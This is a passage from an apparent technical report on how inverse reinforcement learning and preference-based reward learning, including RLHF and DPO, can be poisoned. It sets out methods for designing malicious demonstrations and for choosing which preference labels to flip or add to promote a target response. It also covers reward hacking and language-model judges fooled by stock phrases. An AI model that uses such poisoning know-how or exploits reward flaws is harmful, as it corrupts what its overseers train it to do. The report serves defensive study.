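subject to Σ p(τ) φ(τ) = μ

The solution is the exponential rule for trajectory probabilities:

P(τ) = exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z

The vector w holds one reward weight per feature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find the weights, the program starts with a guess, computes the average features the guess predicts, and moves w in the direction of μ minus the prediction. If drivers use a street more often than predicted, its weight goes up. The problem is convex, so the program cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. However, Z is a sum over every possible trajectory, so computing it exactly is practical only in small environments.

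The demonstrations affect the result only through the average μ, so an attacker does not need to corrupt any particular trip as long as the attack shifts that average.

For the delivery robot, with one choice per trip, the formula reduces to

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of trips by A. Drivers who take A three times in four lead the program to infer a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1.

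### Why a small change can reverse the inferred reward

The inferred gap is 0.04 in favour of A if the drivers take A on 51 per cent of trips, and 0.04 in favour of B if they take A on 49 per cent. If A is truly better, that shift raises the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards from 0 to 1, although only 20 trips in 1,000 have changed.

Strong preferences make this reversal harder. A driver who follows the exponential rule with true rewards of 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B takes A on only 55 per cent of trips, so an attacker can put B ahead by falsifying 51 of 1,000 trips. A driver who responds to the same gap twenty times as strongly takes A on 98 per cent of trips, so the attacker has to falsify 483.

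Skalse and Abate ask whether IRL can, in general, tolerate small deviations from its behavioural model, the rule it assumes turns a reward function into the demonstrator's policy. They consider demonstrators whose policies always stay within a small distance of the model's prediction and are ones the model could produce. They prove that the reward error stays below a chosen limit for all such demonstrators if and only if any two reward functions further apart than that limit lead to policies further apart than the allowed deviation.

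Their next theorem shows that the usual models fail this test. It assumes finitely many states and actions and has three conditions:

1. The behavioural model is continuous, so a tiny change in the reward makes only a tiny change in the policy.
2. The reward functions under consideration include every one of some fixed Euclidean length.
3. The measure of distance between policies becomes small whenever their Euclidean distance does.

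Under these conditions, the STARC distance can reach its maximum of 1 however small the deviation is. The theorem covers maximum causal entropy IRL, a version of maximum entropy IRL for environments where chance affects what happens next.

The proof uses demonstrators who barely care which action they take. A reward function close to zero produces nearly the same behaviour as its negative. Setting a minimum length for reward functions does not exclude such pairs, because potential shaping can increase a reward function's length without affecting behaviour. For example, the robot goes by A on 50.5 per cent of trips with the reward (5.01, 4.99) and on 49.5 per cent with (4.99, 5.01), although both rewards are long.

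The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every demonstrator, but it does not show that a small change misleads IRL when preferences are strong. Suppose an owner knows that honest drivers take the better of two routes at least 90 per cent of the time. The owner can then exclude the near-indifferent rewards, so the second condition no longer holds, and changing 1 per cent of the trips cannot reverse the inferred ranking of the two routes. Skalse and Abate allow for this kind of restriction because a single contrived pair of rewards is enough to fail their definition.

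But a strong preference for the best route makes the order of the others easy to change. Suppose a driver takes A on 98 per cent of trips, B on 1.5 per cent and C on 0.5 per cent. Moving one trip in a hundred from B to C swaps B and C in the inferred order, giving a STARC distance of 0.20. The robot still takes A, so a rollout test would show no loss.

IRL is also sensitive to errors in some of its assumptions. Skalse and Abate prove that it cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 if its discount factor or its model of where actions lead is even slightly wrong. Misjudging how consistently the demonstrator chooses better actions does not cause this problem.

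### How an attacker designs the demonstrations

Alipanah (2025), in *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, works out the most damaging demonstrations for an attacker who must resemble the honest expert. The attacker knows the environment, the true reward weights w* and the expert's behaviour, and supplies a fraction δ of the demonstrations. Let xₜ(s, a) be the probability that the malicious policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, an occupancy measure with a separate entry for each step. The attacker solves:

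minimise Σ γᵗ xₜ(s, a) φ(s) · w*

subject to:

1. ‖Σ xₜ(s, a) φ(s) − μ‖ ≤ ε
2. Σₐ xₜ(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) xₜ₋₁(s′, a′) for every state s and every step t after the start
3. Σₐ x₀(s, a) = p₀(s), the probability of starting in s
4. xₜ(s, a) ≥ 0

The objective is the malicious policy's true return. The similarity constraint keeps the policy's average features within a Euclidean distance ε of the expert's average μ, and the remaining constraints ensure that a real policy could produce the occupancy frequencies. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. The attacker converts the solution into a policy and runs it to generate trajectories. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses occupancy measures, in its case to help owners deliberately mislead IRL.

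It may seem odd that the attacker minimises the return of the demonstrations instead of the return of the agent trained on them. Alipanah proves that the two goals coincide if the trained agent reproduces the average features of the mixed data:

V(trained agent) = (1 − δ) V(expert) + δ V(attacker)

If honest drivers always take route A, and a tenth of the trips are malicious ones that take route B, the agent earns an average reward of 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 per trip.

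The attacker's average features differ from the expert's by at most ε, so the equation also implies that the agent's loss is at most δ × ε × ‖w*‖, where ‖w*‖ is the Euclidean length of the true weights. Halving either the malicious share δ or the permitted difference ε halves this limit.

The result depends on the agent matching the averages. A robot that always takes the route with the higher inferred reward would keep choosing A when a tenth of the trips are malicious, but would switch entirely to B once malicious trips made up more than half of the log. The proof also omits the discounting in the attacker's objective, so it is exact only when γ is 1.

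### Results in two grid worlds

Alipanah tested the attack in two small environments.

| | CliffWorld | Four Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal while avoiding a cliff | Find a goal through narrow passages between rooms |
| Steps per trajectory | 10 | 50 |
| Reward at the goal | +10 | +1 |
| Reward at a hazard | −10 | −3 |
| Reward for each step | −1 | −1 |
| Largest similarity bound ε | 10 | 30 |
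| Random seeds | 30 | 24 |

Each dataset had 1,000 trajectories, with the share of non-expert ones varying from none to all. The expert usually took good actions but sometimes chose others. Alipanah used maximum entropy IRL to infer a reward from each dataset, trained a new agent on that reward, and measured the agent's return under the true reward. She also replaced the malicious trajectories with ones from a random policy under the same similarity constraint, to separate the effect of deliberate harm from that of merely being different.

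The agent's performance fell by up to three times as much when 10 per cent of the demonstrations were malicious as when 10 per cent were random. Three was the largest ratio, not the typical one. The companion paper, *Generating Malicious Demonstration Policies to Exploit Vulnerabilities in IRL* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025), reports the same result. In CliffWorld, according to the thesis, 10 per cent malicious data did about as much damage as 50 per cent random data. If damage grew in proportion to the share, that would be a ratio of five, which is above the reported maximum of three, so the two comparisons probably come from different settings.

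Loosening the similarity constraint by raising ε increased the damage from the malicious policy more than from the random one. In CliffWorld, damage from random trajectories levelled off at high values of ε, because a random policy does not use the extra freedom to choose more harmful actions. The malicious policy kept lowering the agent's return, and its errors clustered near the cliff edge even though the optimisation did not specifically target those squares.

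In *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, Alipanah and Pant (2025) reported that malicious data, at 10 per cent of the total, reduced the return in CliffWorld by about 10 points, from around 16 with expert data alone. They also found that demonstrations with features close to the expert's did much less damage, even when they made up a large share of the data.

### Why Four Rooms held up better

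In the thesis's heat maps, performance in CliffWorld drops over a wide range of settings, while Four Rooms stays robust except at the highest malicious shares and similarity bounds. Alipanah suggests that Four Rooms is more robust because its penalties are milder, its larger state space makes a few bad visits count for less, and its longer trajectories give the agent time to recover. Because the two environments differ in all three respects, the experiments cannot show how much each one contributes.

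The limit on damage suggests that malicious demonstrations do more harm in CliffWorld than in Four Rooms mainly because CliffWorld's rewards are larger. In CL2-UWaterloo's *Adversarial Attacks on Maximum Entropy IRL*, the code for the experiments, the features are visits to each state, so w* lists the reward of each square. The step cost is the same everywhere and can be left out. CliffWorld has a goal worth 10 and five cliff squares worth −10, so ‖w*‖ is about 24. Four Rooms has a goal worth 1 and one hazard worth −3, so ‖w*‖ is about 3. Each unit of ε can therefore do up to eight times as much harm in CliffWorld. The plots show a smaller difference in the same direction. With only malicious demonstrations and ε = 10, returns fall from around 16 to roughly −80 in CliffWorld, and from around 0 to roughly −25 in Four Rooms.

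The same ε also lets the attacker change a larger share of a trajectory in CliffWorld than in Four Rooms. Moving one visit from one square to another changes the features by √2, so at ε = 10 the attacker can move about seven visits, which is most of a CliffWorld trajectory but only a seventh of a Four Rooms trajectory.

However, calling Four Rooms "robust" is generous. With 10 per cent malicious data and the loosest bound, its plotted returns fall by roughly 8 points, nearly as much as the 10-point fall in CliffWorld. A loss of that size is hard to see in the plot because the colour scale runs down to −70.

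These numbers also give reason to doubt that the damaging attacks were subtle. If the agent matches the mixed averages, an attacker who controls 10 per cent of the data in CliffWorld needs an ε of at least 4 to cause a 10-point loss. An ε of 4 is enough to move about three of the ten visits. With an ε of 0.5, the attacker could cause a loss of little more than a point. The results show that IRL is vulnerable to a well-informed attacker with a moderate share of the data and some room to deviate from the expert. They provide less evidence about an attacker who must look almost exactly like the expert, and none about environments too large for the optimisation.

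### Limiting each contributor

The loss grows with the malicious share, whatever the trajectories look like. An owner who records the source of each trajectory and caps each contributor's influence can therefore restrain even an attacker who passes every similarity test. With 20 verified drivers, the program can average each driver's features separately and then average the 20 results. One malicious driver then controls 5 per cent of μ, however many trips that driver submits.

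The cap fails if one person can register as ten drivers, so it needs identity checks. Even with those checks, several colluding drivers can combine their shares. Checking the finished model is a poor substitute for the cap. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) found that a few poisoned demonstrations could make an AI agent leak confidential information with over 80 per cent success, and that the safeguards it tested, including four guardrail models, failed to detect or prevent this.

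A 5 per cent cap also limits what the program can learn from honest specialists. If only one driver knows how to cross the mountains in winter, the cap may leave the program with too little evidence about that route. The owner could raise the cap for that part of the network after checking the driver's trips in person.

### Using an average that resists outliers

A few extreme trajectories can greatly shift an ordinary average. One alternative is the median of means, which divides the trajectories into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to train a policy when a constant fraction of the data may be arbitrary. It proves nearly the same error guarantees as for ordinary imitation of clean demonstrations. The method copies actions directly, so the guarantees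 do not automatically apply to an inferred reward.

The groups have to be small enough that clean groups outnumber contaminated ones. If 100 of 1,000 trajectories are malicious, they could contaminate 100 groups. Splitting the trajectories into groups of four gives 250 groups, so at least 150 are clean.

Whether a robust average stops a similarity-constrained attacker depends on how the attacker spreads the harm across trajectories. The constraint applies to the malicious policy's average, not to each trajectory, so an attacker could imitate the expert nine times and walk off the cliff on the tenth. A robust average would largely ignore that tenth trajectory. If every malicious trajectory deviates slightly instead, none is an outlier and the bias remains.

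Robust averages can also erase honest variation. Suppose honest drivers take A on 55 per cent of trips. In groups of four, the median share is 50 per cent, so the program infers that the routes are equally good, even without an attacker. When experts differ for good reasons, the owner can model the differences instead of suppressing them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) extends maximum entropy IRL to allow for demonstrators with biased rewards and varying consistency. This method suits demonstrators who are trying to help, but an attacker who closely imitates a good expert could be rated as highly expert and gain more influence.

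### Training on several plausible rewards

Instead of trusting one inferred reward, an agent can aim to do reasonably well under all the plausible ones. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called PAGAR. It keeps every reward function under which no policy beats the demonstrations by more than a chosen tolerance. The agent then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

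minimise over π: max over r in the set of [maxπ′ Uᵣ(π′) − Uᵣ(π)]

Uᵣ(π) is the return of policy π under reward r. In training, one part of the program searches for the reward under which the agent's return is furthest below the best possible return. A second policy estimates that best return, and the agent improves in response.

Suppose an attacker has reduced the share of trips by A to 49 per cent, and the candidates for the rewards of A and B are the true pair (1.0, 0.8) and the reversed pair (0.8, 1.0). The demonstrations fall short of the best policy by 0.102 a trip under the true pair and 0.098 under the reversed pair. With a tolerance of 0.11, both pairs stay in the set, and the agent splits its trips evenly and loses 0.1 a trip. With a tolerance of 0.10, only the reversed pair stays, so the agent always takes B and loses 0.2 a trip.

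The method helps only if the true reward remains in the set. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops a general form of worst-case choice under the same assumption. It also calculates the agent's largest possible loss under any candidate reward, so an owner can see before deployment whether the data are informative enough. In the robot's case that loss is 0.1, and an owner who finds it too high needs more demonstrations or other evidence.

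A similarity constraint limits how much malicious data can increase the demonstrations' shortfall under the true reward. The increase is at most δ × ε × ‖w*‖, where δ is the largest malicious share, ε is the largest deviation that screening would miss and ‖w*‖ is the scale of the rewards. An owner who can estimate all three can add their product to the tolerance. Zhou and Li designed PAGAR for demonstrations that are too few or too ambiguous to identify the task, so using it against a saboteur goes beyond their guarantees. Those guarantees also require some policy to do well across the whole set.

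Disagreement between honest experts makes the agent more cautious. If one driver always takes route A and another always takes route B, and the program assumes both are optimal, only rewards that value the routes equally fit both drivers' choices. A looser assumption allows rewards that favour either route, and the agent hedges between them. If A is better for light parcels and B for heavy ones, the owner would do better to add parcel weight to the state.

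### Screening trajectories before training

Alipanah also tried to detect malicious trajectories without labelled examples. She trained a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress each trajectory into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and reconstruct the trajectory's actions from it. If malicious trajectories have a different structure, their embeddings should form separate clusters.

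In Four Rooms, plots of the embeddings showed the expert's trajectories well apart from the malicious ones, and the distance grew as ε rose. In CliffWorld, where each unit of deviation did the most damage, the two kinds overlapped and the expert's own trajectories split into several small groups, so detection was weakest there.

The Four Rooms result is less encouraging than it looks. The plots cover bounds of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 150 and 300, while the attack experiments went no higher than 30. Two 50-step trajectories can differ by at most about 71 in their visit counts, so the three largest bounds in the plots did not constrain the attacker. The thesis reports no detection or false-alarm rates, and its plots colour the points by source, which a real defender would not know.

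Even an imperfect filter can help by reducing δ. If it removes 80 of 100 malicious trajectories and 45 of 900 honest ones, the malicious share falls from 10 to 2.3 per cent. But an attacker who knows the filter could add its score to the similarity constraint and choose trajectories that pass.

The expert's trajectories in CliffWorld form scattered groups, which suggests that deleting unusual trajectories would also remove some honest ones. It is safer to hold back the flagged trajectories and have someone replay a sample, starting with those that pass close to a hazard.

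## Learning a reward from comparisons that may be falsified

Comparisons cost less to collect than demonstrations, and they give a dishonest judge less control over the data, because the judge can only pick one of two trips and cannot change either. But there is no recorded correct answer to check the choice against, and a few well-placed false choices can reverse what the program learns.

### From answers to rewards

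The usual way to turn comparisons into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that judges tend to choose the trajectory with the higher total reward, and do so more reliably as the gap grows:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. To fit a reward model, a program looks for the rewards that make the recorded answers most likely, which means minimising

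−Σ log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

Each answer raises the preferred trajectory's reward and lowers the other's. The size of the change is proportional to the probability that the model currently assigns to the opposite answer, so the most surprising answers change the rewards most. The fit converges when the changes from all the answers cancel out.

If 60 of 100 judges prefer the trip by A to the trip by B, the learned reward gap satisfies σ(gap) = 0.6, so the gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Flipping ten of the answers for A produces a tie. Flipping eleven leaves 49 for A and 51 for B, so the gap becomes ln(49/51), or about −0.04, and the program learns that B is better. Maximum entropy IRL gives the same formula for a robot with one decision, counting trips instead of votes.

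### Direct preference optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second stage trains the policy on the fitted reward. For a language model with prompt x and response y, the program solves:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it was before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets how strongly the program holds the policy near the reference. The best policy has an exact form, with Z(x) making the probabilities add up to 1:

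π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns this equation round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

R(x, y) = τ log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + τ log Z(x)

Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels Z(x), because both responses answer the same prompt. The resulting formula contains only the policy and the reference, so the program can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. An owner who uses DPO has no separate reward model to inspect, but the policy still implies a reward, and false answers distort that reward in the same way.

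A small τ magnifies the distortion. If the robot starts with an even split between the routes and τ is 0.1, it takes A on 98 per cent of trips after training on the 60 honest votes for A. Flipping eleven of those votes reduces this to 40 per cent.

### How few false answers are enough

The robot's eleven flips are 11 per cent of the data, but an attacker who wants to change the reward of just one outcome may need far fewer. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped labels to promote the outcome that a model trained on unaltered labels ranked lowest. They measured success as the share of other outcomes that the target then outranked.

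| Data | Labels flipped | Success of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Safety comparisons for a language model | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon product reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon product reviews | 5% | 100% |
| Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot | 10% | About 90% |
| Two other simulated robots | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | Nearly 50% |

The 0.3 per cent figure amounts to about 90 labels in a dataset of 30,000 pairs and comes from a single run, whereas the other results average five runs. Wu and colleagues attribute it largely to the dataset, in which identical responses appear in many comparisons, so flipping the labels for one response and its near-copies determines its reward. They also trained a language model on the poisoned reward, this time with a randomly chosen target response. The model gave that response less than 1 per cent of the time without an attack, 93 per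 cent of the time with 1 per cent of labels flipped, and 99 per cent of the time with 5 per cent flipped.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly fell in any of these settings, so an owner who checks only that number would probably miss the attack. A simpler model helped a little. On the Amazon data, a linear reward model withstood about twice as many flips as a neural network before the attack reached 100 per cent success. *PoisonBench* tested 22 language models and found that larger ones were not always more resistant, so choosing a larger model is not a reliable protection.

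Changing a model's general style takes more flipped labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) used an attack from *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) that makes a model's answers longer. Flipping 5 per cent of labels lengthened the answers of three language models by 25 to 44 per cent on one dataset and by 55 to 163 per cent on another.

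Kusaka and colleagues then asked how many of those flips were necessary. If a reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features, the labels affect it only through one total:

Σ pᵢ [φ(yᵢ) − φ(zᵢ)]

Here φ(yᵢ) and φ(zᵢ) are the features of the two responses in comparison i, and pᵢ is the share of judges who prefer the first. Any two sets of labels with the same total produce the same reward. For the robot whose reward depends only on a route's share of main roads, flipping one comparison between trips that differ by 1.0 in that share moves the total as far as flipping two between trips that differ by 0.5. An attacker therefore needs fewer flips if it targets comparisons between very different trips.

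This reduced the number of flips by 8 to 13 per cent on the first dataset and by 20 to 30 per cent on the second. On the second dataset, it also weakened the effect on length for all three models and halved it for the smallest. The reduction comes from redundancy, so it is larger when comparisons far outnumber features. There was no reduction on a third dataset, where there were 3,820 comparisons and the models had at least 3,072 features.

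This is consistent with the earlier result in which a robot with a single feature resisted poisoned numerical rewards. That robot was safe because its one feature could not represent the reward the attacker wanted. Kusaka and colleagues compare only feature sets that can represent the attacker's reward, and among those the smaller set is never harder to attack.

### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

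An attacker who can only add comparisons has a harder task than one who can flip them. Reversing the robot's 60-to-40 vote for A takes 11 flips but 21 additions, because each flip removes a vote for A as well as adding one for B.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many added pairs are enough to teach a chosen policy. Their attacker knows the environment and can construct a pair with any desired difference in features. If there is no honest data, the attacker only has to overcome the penalty that the reward model places on large weights, and this number of pairs suffices:

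λ‖ω†‖² / 0.278, rounded up

where λ is the strength of the penalty and ‖ω†‖ is the length of the weights the attacker wants. With λ = 1 and a length of 2, that is 15 pairs. With 1,000 honest comparisons already in the dataset, the corresponding formula for single-step tasks gives about 14,400.

That second number isn't reassuring, because it is an upper limit on what the smallest attack needs, and it can be very loose. Reversing a vote of 600 to 400, for example, takes 201 additions. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* says these results show that attackers must add a number of pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset, but the bounds don't establish this. Nika and colleagues prove a lower limit for DPO, but it falls as the honest dataset grows and eventually drops below zero. It supports the narrower conclusion that DPO resists attack better than ordinary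 RLHF when the attacker's policy is very far from the reference and the honest dataset is small.

### When a given number of flips cannot succeed

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives an owner a way to rule out attacks that flip labels. It assumes a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Flipping a label then shifts the gradient of the DPO loss (how the loss changes with the weights) by an amount that doesn't depend on the current policy. The shift is the difference in features between the two responses, multiplied by β, which plays the role of τ above.

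At the attacker's target policy, the honest data produce a gradient g that would move the weights away from that policy. To cancel it, the attacker must flip comparison labels so that the resulting shifts in the gradient add up to −g. Each flip shifts the gradient by a vector of length at most 2β, so the attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. If ‖g‖ is 10 and β is 1, the attacker needs at least five.

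Flips that point in different directions partly cancel, which gives a stricter test. No attack with K flips can reach the target exactly if

‖g‖² > B² [K + μK(K − 1)]

where B is the length of the largest shift and μ is the greatest similarity in direction between any two shifts, from 0 to 1. With B = 2 and μ = 0.2, the test rules out every attack with nine flips or fewer. It says nothing about ten, since failing the test doesn't mean that an attack exists. The owner also has to repeat the calculation for each target.

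The experiments used Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. The researchers secretly flipped 7 of 50 labels, took the resulting policy as the target, and had two algorithms look for flips that would produce it. Both found the same seven. In a larger test, the researchers secretly flipped 10 of 401 labels. They chose these fractions, 14 and 2.5 per cent, in advance, so the fractions are not estimates of how few labels an attacker needs in general.

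### Correcting for a known error rate

Judges also make honest mistakes, and statisticians have a standard remedy for those. If each answer has the same chance ε of coming out reversed, a true share p for A turns into an observed share of (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.1, a true share of 60 per cent becomes 58 per cent, and the correction recovers the true share, (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.6.

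When 49 of 100 judges appear to prefer A, as in the attacked data, the correction gives a share of (0.49 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.4875. This is still below half, and the inferred gap in favour of B grows from 0.04 to 0.05. A more accurate estimate of the error rate would not help. Random errors pull a share towards one half but cannot carry it across, so the correction moves every share further from one half on the side where it already lies. If an attacker has already pushed the share across, the correction makes the false majority larger.

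Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, with 30 per cent of labels flipped, to test a version of DPO by Chowdhury and colleagues that builds this correction into the loss. They gave it the exact flip rate and measured the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean labels. The correction reduced the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010 when the flips were random, but raised it from 0.289 to 1.079 when they were targeted.

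### Discarding answers that look wrong

Another approach is to train a model, remove the answers that fit it worst, and train again. This works if the first model is roughly right. On the attacked data, the first model scores B slightly higher than A, so the answers that fit worst are the 49 for A, all of them honest. If the owner removes 16 of these, 33 answers for A remain against 51 for B, and the gap in favour of B grows to 0.44, which is larger than the original gap in favour of A.

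Wu and colleagues tried this defence, removing one and a half times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped. They also tried two methods that search for anomalous data and one that adds randomness to training. None worked consistently, and the attack on the safety dataset remained nearly 100 per cent successful. Yang and colleagues tested a gentler version of the defence, which keeps every answer but gives less weight to those that fit badly. It did almost as much harm as the random-error correction, with a divergence of 1.066 under targeted flips.

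### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

A pessimistic owner allows for false answers without trying to identify them. If 49 of the 100 answers favour A and up to eleven may be false, then between 38 and 60 would favour A if all were honest, and A's reward minus B's lies between −0.49 and 0.41. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance over that range.

Comparisons show only differences in reward, so the agent needs a baseline, and the reference policy can serve as one. If the robot's reference policy takes A and B equally often, taking either one more often could make the robot worse off, so it keeps the even split and the attack has no effect.

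Pessimism can make the robot miss an improvement when the data are clean. With 60 honest votes for A, the range runs from 49 to 71, so B could still be better and the robot again stays with the even split. It moves to A only if at least 62 judges prefer A. Pessimism is therefore most useful when the reference policy is already acceptable and the comparisons are meant to improve it.

### Removing the answers that could do most harm

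In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published Trim-K, a method that selects comparisons by how much damage a flip could do, regardless of how likely the flip is.

1. Choose K, an upper limit on the number of false labels.
2. Give each comparison an impact score, which is β times the length of the difference in features between its two responses. Flipping the label doesn't change the score, so an attacker cannot hide a comparison this way.
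3. Remove the K comparisons with the highest scores.
4. Run DPO on the rest.

A softer version keeps the K comparisons but gives them less weight, and gives the least to those with the highest scores. Either version can also penalize moving the policy's parameters away from those of the reference.

The guarantee covers every attack with at most K flips, including attacks by someone who knows the defence. It limits the error in the gradient to

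(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

where N is the number of comparisons, S is the sum of the K highest scores and δ is the highest score that remains. The first term covers the loss of honest data and the second covers flips that survive the trimming. Dividing the total by a measure of how sharply the loss curves gives a limit on how far the weights can end up from those of clean training. The proof needs a log-linear policy whose weights stay in a bounded region during training, so it does not extend to training a whole language model.

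This guarantee is always weaker than the one without any defence, where K flips can shift the gradient by at most S/N. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 1.5 and the rest score at most 0.4. The limit on the shift is then 0.116 with trimming and 0.075 without it. Trimming can still do better in practice, because removing honest data may shift the gradient much less than the formula allows, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

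The table shows the divergence from the clean policy in the main experiment, again with 30 per cent of labels flipped in every column but the first.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the highest-impact pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for a known flip rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
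| Penalty alone | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Worst case over similar datasets | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K works very well when the attacker flips exactly the comparisons it removes. The targeted attack chose its flips by the direction in which they would push the policy, regardless of how far, and Trim-K removed only 42 per cent of them. Of the pairs it removed, 58 per cent were honest, so the share of false comparisons in the data fell only from 30 to about 25 per cent, and the policy ended up further from the clean policy than with no defence.

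Most of the protection against targeted flips came from the penalty, which alone cut the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming reduced it by a further 9 per cent. An older method had the best result against these flips. It guards against the worst dataset close to the recorded one, which is similar to the pessimism described above. In this experiment it also worked by keeping the policy near the reference.

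The zeros for Trim-K in the first column are for an owner who knows there was no attack and sets K to zero. If the owner wrongly allowed for 30 per cent false labels, the divergence would be 0.018, or 0.007 with the softer version.

A flip rate of 30 per cent is much higher than the rates at which Wu and colleagues' attacks succeeded. Yang and colleagues tried lower rates on samples of 6,000 comparisons from three datasets. With 5 per cent of labels flipped, the versions with a penalty ended up at least about twice as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO, because the penalty distorted training more than the attack did. Their measure also averages over many responses, so it could stay small even if an attacker promoted one harmful response. Training several models on separate parts of the data and combining their votes, as with the split logs described earlier, may work better against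 small, narrow attacks.

### When honest judges disagree

Wu and colleagues point out that even careful manual screening cannot reliably find false labels, since an odd answer may express an unusual preference. If eleven of the robot's 100 judges use wheelchairs and prefer B because its drop-off point has a ramp, their answers could turn 60 votes for A into 49, exactly as the attacker's flips did. Someone with only the labels could not distinguish the two cases.

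Each defence treats such a minority differently. The correction for random errors understates its size. If the assumed error rate is 10 per cent, a genuine minority of 20 per cent counts as 12.5 per cent, and one of 10 per cent is not counted at all. Discarding badly fitting answers removes the minority's votes first. Pessimism keeps the agent close to its reference policy, which suits the minority only if that policy already did. Trim-K ignores which way people voted, but it deletes comparisons between very different responses, which could be the ones that show the minority's needs most clearly.

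An attack differs from a real minority in who gave the answers, so the owner has to check who gave them. Asking 400 verified customers the same question would give the true share who prefer A to within about five percentage points, enough to tell 60 per cent from 49. If the new share is near 60 per cent, the recorded answers are suspect. If it is near 49, the disagreement is real, and the owner should find out which customers prefer B and let the reward depend on whose parcel the robot is carrying.

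## Training reward models to resist misleading outputs

A reward model trained on honest answers from verified customers can still score some outputs wrongly. It learns from the outputs that people compared and extrapolates to score others. For example, if it has learned to give higher scores to confident wording in the delivery robot's logs, rewording the log of a trip by B more confidently raises the score without improving the trip.

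### Why training finds these outputs without an attacker

During training, the agent tries many outputs, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases.

Under the exponential formula for the best policy in RLHF, a rare error can become common. Suppose the robot's reference policy uses an odd wording in one log out of 1,000, and logs with this wording score 1.0 higher than ordinary logs. With τ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wording by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it appears in 96 per cent of logs. If those logs scored only 0.3 higher, the wording would appear in 2 per cent.

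Handwritten checks fail in the same way, because the people who write them test them on the behaviour they expect. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies rewards that correlate with the true reward in the states a reference policy visits. In other states the two can differ by any amount, and intensive training can lead an agent into those states. For example, human drivers who scan more parcels also deliver more, but a robot rewarded for scans can scan the same parcels repeatedly without delivering more.

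Automated graders of text can also be misled. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a short stock phrase or a single colon could earn a high score from a language model acting as judge, regardless of the answer's quality.

An owner can leave a flawed reward as it is and restrict the policy instead. Liu and colleagues train the agent for the worst case among all rewards that have a correlation r with the recorded one. This amounts to maximising

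r E[R̃] − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E[R̃]²)

Here R̃ is the recorded reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and E[R̃] is its average under the new policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy, d, is from the reference policy's, d_ref. It equals the sum of d²/d_ref over all states and actions, minus 1. If the true reward has the assumed correlation, the expression is a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations.

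Suppose r is 0.9, half of the reference policy's logs are good and score about +1, and the odd wording appears once in 1,000 logs and scores +3. Always writing the good kind of log guarantees an improvement of about 0.84 standard deviations. Always using the odd wording could leave the owner 11 standard deviations worse off, so the agent avoids it. The agent would also avoid an excellent route that the reference policy had tried only once in 1,000 trips. Missing such routes is a reason to improve the reward model itself.

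### Process reward models under increasing pressure

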